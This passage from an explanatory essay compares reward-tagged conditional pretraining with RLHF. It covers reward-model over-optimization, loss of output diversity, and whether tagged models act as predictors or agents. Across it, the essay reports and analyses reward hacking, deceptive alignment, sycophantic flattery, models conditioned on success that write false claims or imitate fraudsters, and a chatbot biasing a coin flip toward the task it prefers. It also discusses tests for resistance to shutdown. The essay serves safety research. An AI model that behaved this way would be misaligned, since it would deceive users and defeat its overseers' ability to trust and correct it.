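Korbak and colleagues call the objective of conditional training "myopic". During training, the next token always comes from the corpus, whatever the model predicted, so the model can't lower its loss by steering a document towards an easier ending. RLHF, by contrast, trains the opening words of a reply using the score for the whole reply. If replies that begin with a compliment tend to score highly, training makes the compliment more probable. Korbak and colleagues suggest that conditional training's simpler objective might make long-term goals less likely. They give the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later.

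The contrast is smaller than the word "myopic" suggests. Basic RLHF scores one reply at a time, so it doesn't reward consequences that come after the reply. Training on next-token prediction also doesn't make a network short-sighted internally. In a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, predictions late in a text use internal states computed earlier, so training shapes the early states to help with later predictions. A model that predicts detective stories well may have to represent the likely ending long before it comes.

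What a tag covers can matter more than the training loss. Suppose a company tags whole customer conversations as GOOD if the customer renewed a subscription. A model trained on these conversations and prompted with GOOD then favours openings that usually lead to renewal. Although it has learned only to predict the next token, it steers towards an outcome at the end of the conversation. The short-horizon argument is therefore much stronger for sentence tags than for tags that record outcomes. Even for sentence tags it remains a conjecture, because no experiment in the 2023 study tested for long-term goals.

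### Exploiting a flawed reward model

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as beginning when a higher score means a lower true reward. To study it without constant human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, trained language models against the smaller reward models, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

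The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted it well:

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, draws n replies, and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for reinforcement learning at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the whole gain is gone at 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, the curve looks like this:

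| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The smaller reward model's score meanwhile keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score gets no warning. Larger reward models lowered b, which raises the peak and moves it further out. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

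How much a method exploits errors seems to depend mostly on how far it raises the smaller model's score, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is especially prone to it. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did, but the two methods looked similar when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score. Reinforcement learning even reached a higher peak gold score.

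Tagging limits in advance how far the model can diverge from the untagged corpus. If one tag covers 5 per cent of texts, the distribution the model is learning diverges from that corpus by log 20, or 3.0. Longer training moves the model towards that distribution but not past it, although separate tags on many sentences can add up to a larger divergence. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

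Offline training alone doesn't provide this protection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods like DPO, which need no separate reward model. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected replies widens, so training can keep pushing them apart. The loss on tagged text, by contrast, is lowest when the model matches the corpus.

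Even so, a tag selects for the scorer's errors. Suppose true quality and the scorer's error vary independently, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is their sum. Texts in the top 5 per cent then score 2.9 above average, but their true quality is only 1.5 above average. The other half of the gain is error, which arises without any reward maximization. In this simple model, however, a stricter threshold never lowers average true quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their curves mainly to replies unlike the reward model's training data. Training on a fixed corpus should produce fewer such replies.

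A KL penalty also limits RLHF, so tagging is not the only method with a limit. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer who stops in time avoids the decline in gold score but needs fresh human ratings to find the peak. With tagging, the developer has to choose a threshold, and a strict one brings back much of the optimization pressure. For example, a tag given to only one text in 10,000 corresponds to a KL divergence of 9.2 nats.

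Gao and colleagues did not experiment with tagging, but they proposed a test for decision transformers that would also suit it. A developer would prompt the model for each score in turn and rate the output with the gold model. This would show whether requesting higher and higher scores eventually makes the text worse, as training for them does.

Their setup also leaves out errors by human raters and deliberate manipulation of the reward model, which they thought their models were too weak to attempt. The problem has continued outside such synthetic setups. GPT-4o's flattery after the April 2025 update is a plausible case of a model trained too hard on what users like, and Wong and colleagues found that inoculation only partly prevented reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Both cases confirm the danger for reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from them how much tagging would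 reduce it because neither includes a tagged model for comparison.

### Variety of output

According to Korbak and colleagues, conditional training doesn't usually cause mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few outputs. Their tagged models did produce somewhat less varied text than ordinarily pretrained models, and the study published no RLHF model for comparison.

There is a mathematical reason to expect RLHF to reduce diversity more than reward tags do. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer one of two synonyms and the base model uses both equally often. The odds among raters are 1.5 to 1, and the RLHF optimum raises these odds to the power of 1 divided by the KL penalty's weight. With a weight of 1, the model uses the preferred word 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters' preference. With a weight of 0.1, the power is 10, and the model uses that word 98 per cent of the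 time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* describes RLHF as raising people's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. A hard tag leaves the two words equally common unless its threshold falls between their scores.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the loss of diversity in a 7-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. A test of whether the summaries contradicted one another found no meaningful difference. Early tests on instruction following also found no meaningful difference, so the abstract's broad claim about diversity rests on the summarization results.

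Across different posts, RLHF reduced variety only slightly, while choosing the best of 16 summaries with the same reward model preserved it on the measures of wording and meaning. This suggests that the loss comes partly from training against the reward model, not just from using its scores. That favours tagging, since a tag also selects from existing text. A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post, although it should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point.

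The RLHF model's outputs were less varied, but Kirk and colleagues found that it also beat the supervised model on news articles, which it had not trained on. In a separate test of instruction following, RLHF generalized much better to the least familiar tasks.

Later work has made the role of reinforcement learning less clear. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that the entropy of replies fell continuously during RLHF. But *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a modified form of RLHF to regain variety while keeping similar quality, so at least part of the loss of variety is avoidable.

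Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through each training stage. The reinforcement learning stage used rewards that a program can check, without a KL penalty, so it was not RLHF. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning in the models' outputs, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

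| Model | Supervised finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised finetuning caused most of the loss of variety, although it is offline and maximizes no reward. The Think model had learned from the reasoning of only two other models, which Karouzos and colleagues think explains its steep loss. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it changed less. It solved only 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, against 93 per cent for Think. Some of the variety that the other models lost was also undesirable, because it came from wrong answers. On one programming test, less than a tenth of the drop remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

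Reinforcement learning can still make a model's answers much less varied on particular tasks. On GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's variety. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that such training also reduced variety on questions the model had not yet solved. Given the same number of attempts, the trained model eventually solved fewer of its own training questions than the base model did.

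The Olmo results suggest that, for tagging, the source of the GOOD text matters as much as the loss. Tagging web text written by millions of people should preserve a good deal of variety. But if only a few sources pass the threshold, or another model writes most of the GOOD text, a tagged model could become as narrow as Think without any reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning after tagging

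Most deployed assistants are trained with reinforcement learning, and a model pretrained on tagged text probably would be too. It would then lose the protection of training only on a fixed corpus, and the remaining benefit would be the reduced need for RLHF that Korbak and colleagues suggested.

In the fitted curve, the term b · d · log d is the part of the gold score lost to over-optimization. With b = 0.4, the loss is 2.2 at d = 4 and 0.55 at d = 2, so as a rough estimate, halving the distance that RLHF has to cover would cut the loss by three quarters. This assumes that the same curve applies to a tagged model, which the 2023 study did not test.

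A better starting model may exploit a reward model's errors just as much when RLHF moves it the same distance from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. But the gap between the two reward models' scores was almost the same, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence from the starting model. If tagged models behave similarly, they will be safer only if developers stop RLHF earlier.

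Developers can also reduce the loss by collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model during RLHF. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k equal rounds add b · d · log k to the final gold score. At d = 4, four rounds would recover the full loss of 2.2. Each round requires new human ratings, whereas tagging requires a scored corpus and a new pretraining run.

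## Does a tagged model behave like a predictor or like an agent?

A model's training method is only indirect evidence of how it behaves. Tagged models are trained with a prediction loss, but a good predictor can imitate people who scheme. At its optimum, RLHF produces a model that samples from a conditional distribution, as a tagged model does, even though the training uses reward. To decide whether a finished model is better described as a predictor or an agent, we have to examine what its outputs estimate and how they change with the context.

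### Text of a known kind

In their post on the 2023 experiments, Korbak and colleagues argue that a tagged model is "still naturally understandable as predicting webtext". When prompted with GOOD, it predicts the kind of web text that the classifier scores well. Developers can read that text, so if the model writes something odd after GOOD, they can search the corpus for sentences with that tag and see whether people wrote similar things.

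Korbak and colleagues add that this anchors the model to the preferences people express on the web. Those preferences are diverse and contradictory, but they typically make catastrophic outcomes very unlikely. They think RLHF can also count as conditioning, but the condition is much less clear.

Staying close to web text constrains a predictor less than it might seem. The web has plenty of thrillers and histories of war, and a predictor will continue them in the same style. This is harmless when the output is a story, but riskier when another program runs the output as commands.

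The phrase "known kind" also needs care, because a GOOD tag conditions only on Detoxify having given the sentence a low toxicity score, and polite slander gets a low score too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares a training corpus to the pictures from a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts the pictures can forecast that tomorrow's will show a diamond, but a thief might have put a photograph in front of the lens. Prompts can therefore condition only on observations, such as what a picture shows, and not on whether the diamond is there. The paper makes the same point about metadata, which someone may have faked or got wrong.

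### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also considers whether a model is still a predictor after RLHF. According to its RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the finetuned model still predicts the pretraining distribution, but under a condition that training selected because it leads to high reward. The main alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that optimizes for reward, perhaps deceptively. The paper calls the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

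If the hypothesis is true, developers can make a model safer by choosing a reward that selects a safer condition. But if the model is an agent with its own aim, it may keep pursuing that aim under any condition.

Some rewards correspond to an obvious condition. If a picture earns a reward of 1 when it contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximizing reward amounts to conditioning on the picture containing a cat. A reward for beauty is harder to interpret. The model might condition on the world being more beautiful, on one rater's taste, or on an artist who wants that rater's approval. All of these could earn the same reward in training. A model rewarded for helpfulness might likewise predict the output of a helpful AI or of an AI pretending to be helpful.

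A tag based on raters' scores has the same ambiguity, since sincere authors and flatterers can both write highly rated text. But the corpus determines how often a perfect predictor imitates each. If sincere authors wrote nine tenths of the answers tagged GOOD, it imitates them nine times out of ten when given that tag. The RLHF optimum would also preserve the base model's proportions, but an actual run trains the model on its own samples, and the model can settle early on whichever kind of author happened to be reinforced.

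*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways in which RLHF might turn a predictor into an agent. In one, a base model needs some machinery for planning because it has to predict people who plan. RLHF might at first make the model predict a very helpful person. Further training could then remove everything except the planning machinery, since the model no longer has to predict anyone else.

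The other concerns how complicated the condition is. A prompt supplies the condition from outside the model, whereas RLHF has to store it in the model's parameters. A full description of what raters like could take up more room there than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what raters like. Training might then favour the simple goal.

Conditional pretraining largely blocks the first of these. In the toxicity experiment, the model had to keep predicting the 95 per cent of sentences tagged BAD until training ended, so it had to retain information about careless or hostile writers. The paper suggests a KL penalty or some continued pretraining for the same purpose in RLHF. Tags give less protection against the second. GOOD is one symbol in the prompt, but the model has to store its meaning in its parameters, and that meaning grows more complicated as the preference does. A tag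 for "no insults" is easier to learn than one for "advice that a doctor would still approve of a year later".

The argument also depends on the tagged text being ordinary text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that finetuning with a prediction loss does not guarantee that the model remains a predictor if the finetuning data differs sharply from the pretraining data. The warning applies most strongly to model-written text selected for high reward, because no process outside training produces such text. *Quark* trains on this kind of data, so there is much less reason to call the resulting model a predictor of web text.

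### Simulators and personas

A network that predicts text by many authors need not share the aims of any of them. For example, it can write both a general's order and a soldier's refusal in the same scene. Some alignment researchers therefore call language models simulators, whose characters may have goals even if the simulator has none. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes this as the view that a model learns the processes that produced its training text, and so indirectly learns about the world.

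*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In the strictest version of this view, finetuning is a form of conditioning, and each training example is evidence about who is writing.

Suppose a model gives a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being careful and 1 per cent to its being malicious. A careful assistant writes insecure code unasked in 0.5 per cent of its answers, and a malicious one in 50 per cent. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice from 1 to 50 per cent, and a second raises it to 99 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, so the probabilities would not have changed. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting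 along these lines.

A sentence tag is much weaker evidence about an author's character, because spiteful people also write clean sentences such as "Posted on Tuesday". If kind authors write clean sentences 1.25 times as often as spiteful ones, one GOOD tag multiplies the odds that the author is kind by only 1.25. Ten in a row would multiply the odds by about nine if the sentences were independent, so a text with a tag on every sentence gives more evidence about its author than a text with one tag at the start.

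Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour its persona explains. They describe two views at opposite extremes. In the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation and any goals belong to the characters. In the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals and merely plays the Assistant.

A model could also fall between a predictor and an agent if it has a router, a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, from a character whose knowledge runs to 2025 to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. The second character would be honest in saying it doesn't know, but the system as a whole would still be concealing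 information.

A reward tag changes which authors a model imitates, and developers can see the tag in the prompt and remove it. RLHF might also create a mechanism that selects which authors to imitate, but it would be somewhere in the model's parameters, where it would be harder to find and remove.

Finetuning probably does more than condition a predictor, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Chatbots have some internal features that their base models lack, although these made up less than 1 per cent of features in one study. Reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behaviour with no human text to imitate, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. As developers use more reinforcement learning, they can rely less on the result being a character from the pretraining text.

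### Predicted authors with aims

Even a perfect predictor can write like someone who is trying to get something. Suppose a user's bus left ten minutes early, and she asks a model to write to the company for a refund. The training corpus contains many such letters, and the developers have tagged each letter as a whole. A POLITE tag means a classifier found the letter civil, and a GRANTED tag means the company paid. The figures below are invented, and the last two columns follow from the others by Bayes' rule.

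| Letter | Share of corpus | Polite | Company paid | After POLITE | After GRANTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50% | yes | 30% | 63% | 35% |
| Request with ticket number and timetable | 25% | yes | 60% | 31% | 35% |
| Request that mentions a missed hospital appointment | 5% | yes | 90% | 6% | 11% |
| Rude threat to tell the newspapers | 20% | no | 40% | 0% | 19% |

With the POLITE tag, the model most often writes a plain request. With the GRANTED tag, it includes the ticket number more often and mentions a hospital appointment about twice as often as the corpus does. Threats remain common because they sometimes work.

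A search for dishonest characters would not catch every problem, as the hospital letter shows. The people whose letters the model imitates may all have been telling the truth, but this user never said that she missed an appointment, so the letter it writes for her is false. The tag has favoured a sincere author whose story happens to work, much as the router favours a character who honestly knows nothing about the Olympics.

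Still, conditioning on success is a weak way to pursue it. A letter drawn from the whole corpus gets a refund 42.5 per cent of the time, and a letter written under GRANTED would get one about 49 per cent of the time. The gain is small because many of the GRANTED letters in the corpus were ordinary ones that happened to succeed. A system that chose whatever worked best would always mention the hospital and succeed 90 per cent of the time.

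When an outcome is harder to achieve, it is less likely to be due to luck. A tag might mark letters that obtained £500 in compensation for a £4 fare. If one letter in 1,000 comes from a practised fraudster, who gets the money half the time, and everyone else gets it one time in 10,000, then fraudsters wrote 83 per cent of the letters with that tag. A model prompted with the tag will usually write like a fraudster. To do this well for a new company, it would have to work out what a fraudster would try there, and therefore what would deceive that company's staff.

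The same concern applies to text that people rated highly, because some of its authors were helpful and others had studied the raters. Most authors with a high score will be helpful if being helpful is an easy way to get it, but when hardly anyone gets that score honestly, the most probable author is someone who planned to be rated highly. A modest threshold therefore makes the model less likely to predict such an author, and it also protects against the scorer's mistakes.

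A predicted author's aim normally ends with the text. If the next prompt called for the bus company's reply, the model would write from the company's side. This differs from an agent that carries one aim from task to task. The difference matters less if the model can send email, because the company receives the false letter whether or not the aim persists.

### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats prediction and goal pursuit as the same process. According to the theory, brains perceive and act to reduce the gap between what they predict and what they sense. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. In this theory, a preference is an expectation that the person acts to fulfil.

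*Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary of active inference by Millidge and colleagues. An ordinary planner starts from a goal and works out what it has to do, whereas an active inference agent assumes it has already reached the goal and infers which actions most probably led there. Prompting with GRANTED applies the same inference to text, because the model predicts what the letter probably looked like given that the company paid.

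Kulveit and colleagues note that a language model, like a brain in this theory, learns to predict its input by reducing prediction error. Its outputs also affect the world, because people follow its plans and publish its text, and software runs on its output. They argue that models are therefore less passive than people assume. In 2023, though, those effects were slow to influence what models learned, because a new generation came only about once a year and its training included little of what the previous one had done.

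Within one conversation, however, a tagged model can respond to a setback that appears in its prompt. Suppose the company refuses a refund and the refusal goes into the prompt. In the corpus, one customer in five writes again after a refusal, and half of those get their money. Nobody who gave up was paid. If the GRANTED tag covers the whole correspondence, every refused customer in the text with that tag wrote again, so a perfect predictor always writes again. It looks as determined as an agent, but its behavior follows from conditional probability alone. Under the POLITE tag, it would write again only about a fifth of the time, assuming polite customers are as persistent as others.

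Active inference describes a tagged model less well when the expected outcome doesn't occur. An active inference agent uses the difference between the expected and actual outcomes to choose its next action. A tagged model has learned only how tagged correspondence continues. After ten refusals, it predicts what people wrote in the rare exchanges that succeeded after ten refusals. If the corpus has no such exchanges, training hardly determines what the model will do.

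Kulveit and colleagues expect this to change as developers feed models' outputs and users' responses back into training. They predict that prediction error alone would then teach models to change the world to match their predictions. That doesn't follow from the loss. If a model's letters made bus companies' replies more uniform, its successor would find those replies easier to predict, but no training step would have rewarded the first model for that effect. Their prediction also depends on successive models being similar enough to identify with one another, which is a substantial assumption. RLHF is closer to what they describe because the model's own output determines its reward, and they list it as a minimal version of this feedback loop.

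*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a test that could detect a drive to make predictions come true. Researchers tell a model that they will run whichever experiment it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then ask again, but say that they will ignore the answer. A model that chooses simple experiments with easily predicted results only in the first case may have this drive.

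### What behaviour could reveal

A predictor should be calibrated, which means that events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. A fair coin is a convenient test because everyone knows the correct probability is 50 per cent. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The task is a question about dice if the coin lands heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words instead of writing a reply.

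The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, with other tasks and with the sides swapped, it gave much more probability to the outcome that led to a task it preferred. Its base model typically stayed near 50 per cent.

Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the view that chatbots are purely predictive models. It shows that Claude no longer predicts ordinary text in this setting, but a predictor conditioned on a good ending would also be biased. Suppose developers tag whole conversations, giving GOOD to 90 per cent of those that continue with dice and 10 per cent of those that continue with poison. A perfect predictor prompted with GOOD then gives heads, which leads to dice, a probability of 0.9, although the coin is fair. This is close to one explanation that Marks and colleagues offer, that the model has learned to predict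 situations that go the way the Assistant prefers.

With sentence tags, the bias should disappear, because "it came up tails" is as clean as "it came up heads". Researchers could run the coin test on models with each kind of tag. A strong bias under sentence tags would suggest that the model is doing something besides conditioning, or at least has learned the tag badly.

The BAD tag allows a similar comparison with the training data. Most sentences in the toxicity corpus had this tag, so a predictor prompted with BAD should produce text that is hardly more toxic than the corpus, whereas a model that has learned to treat BAD as an instruction to offend would produce much more toxic text.

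How often a detail appears in a model's outputs can show whether the model is a predictor or a maximizer. In the refund example, the predictor mentions a hospital in 11 per cent of letters and the maximizer in all of them. This test can't in principle separate tagging from RLHF with a KL penalty, because the optimal RLHF policy also preserves the relative frequencies of equally rewarded texts.

Changing or removing a tag tests whether a behaviour depends on it. For example, the moral reflections that Minder and colleagues added in pretraining made the model safer only when finetuning kept the same token for the assistant's turn. A conditioned predictor should behave this way, but the result isn't strong evidence that the model is one, because policies can depend on context too. The GPT-4.1 models finetuned on insecure code gave far more misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code.

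It would be more informative if a tagged model kept its good behaviour after developers removed GOOD, in contexts where people often write badly, because conditioning on the tag could not explain that. RLHF has no tag to remove, but researchers can leave out the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it continued with the metadata of a programming notebook, as a base model might. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, also without the chat format, it changed the subject every time. The Assistant seems to avoid extremely harmful text even without the chat format, though much of its other behaviour seems to depend on that format.

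Researchers can test whether a model has a single aim by having it write letters for both sides of a dispute. Under the GRANTED tag, a predictor should argue for a refund in the customer's letter and defend the company's interests in the company's. A system with an aim of its own might slant both letters the same way, for instance to keep the user writing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists more direct questions, such as whether the model wants money, what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, and which goal it would give to another AI.

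A predictor imitating an ambitious person would also say that it wants money, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests comparing models' answers with people's. If a model seemed much more goal-directed than people, that would be some evidence against the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, though the model might still be predicting an unusually driven character. The lack of a consistent aim wouldn't prove that a model is a predictor either. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* post on a 2026 study, *The Hot Mess of AI*, raises the possibility that failing systems take nonsensical actions that further no goal, rather than pursue unintended goals. A deceptive model could also give whatever answers the researchers hoped for, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes questioning models only to look for early warning signs, not to certify that they are safe.

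Tagged models can be tested in one more way, because they predict their own tags. Developers normally block the tags during generation, but they could instead read the probability the model gives to GOOD before each sentence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests using predicted metadata to find out what kind of text a model is predicting, and checking how RLHF changes those predictions. Suppose that after RLHF a tagged model writes courteous refund letters but gives GOOD a probability of 0.001 before each sentence, compared with 0.2 in equally courteous real letters. The model's estimate of what it is about to write would then not match how the letter reads, which would give developers a reason to investigate. They would first have to check the tag predictions on ordinary web text, since RLHF does nothing to keep them accurate.
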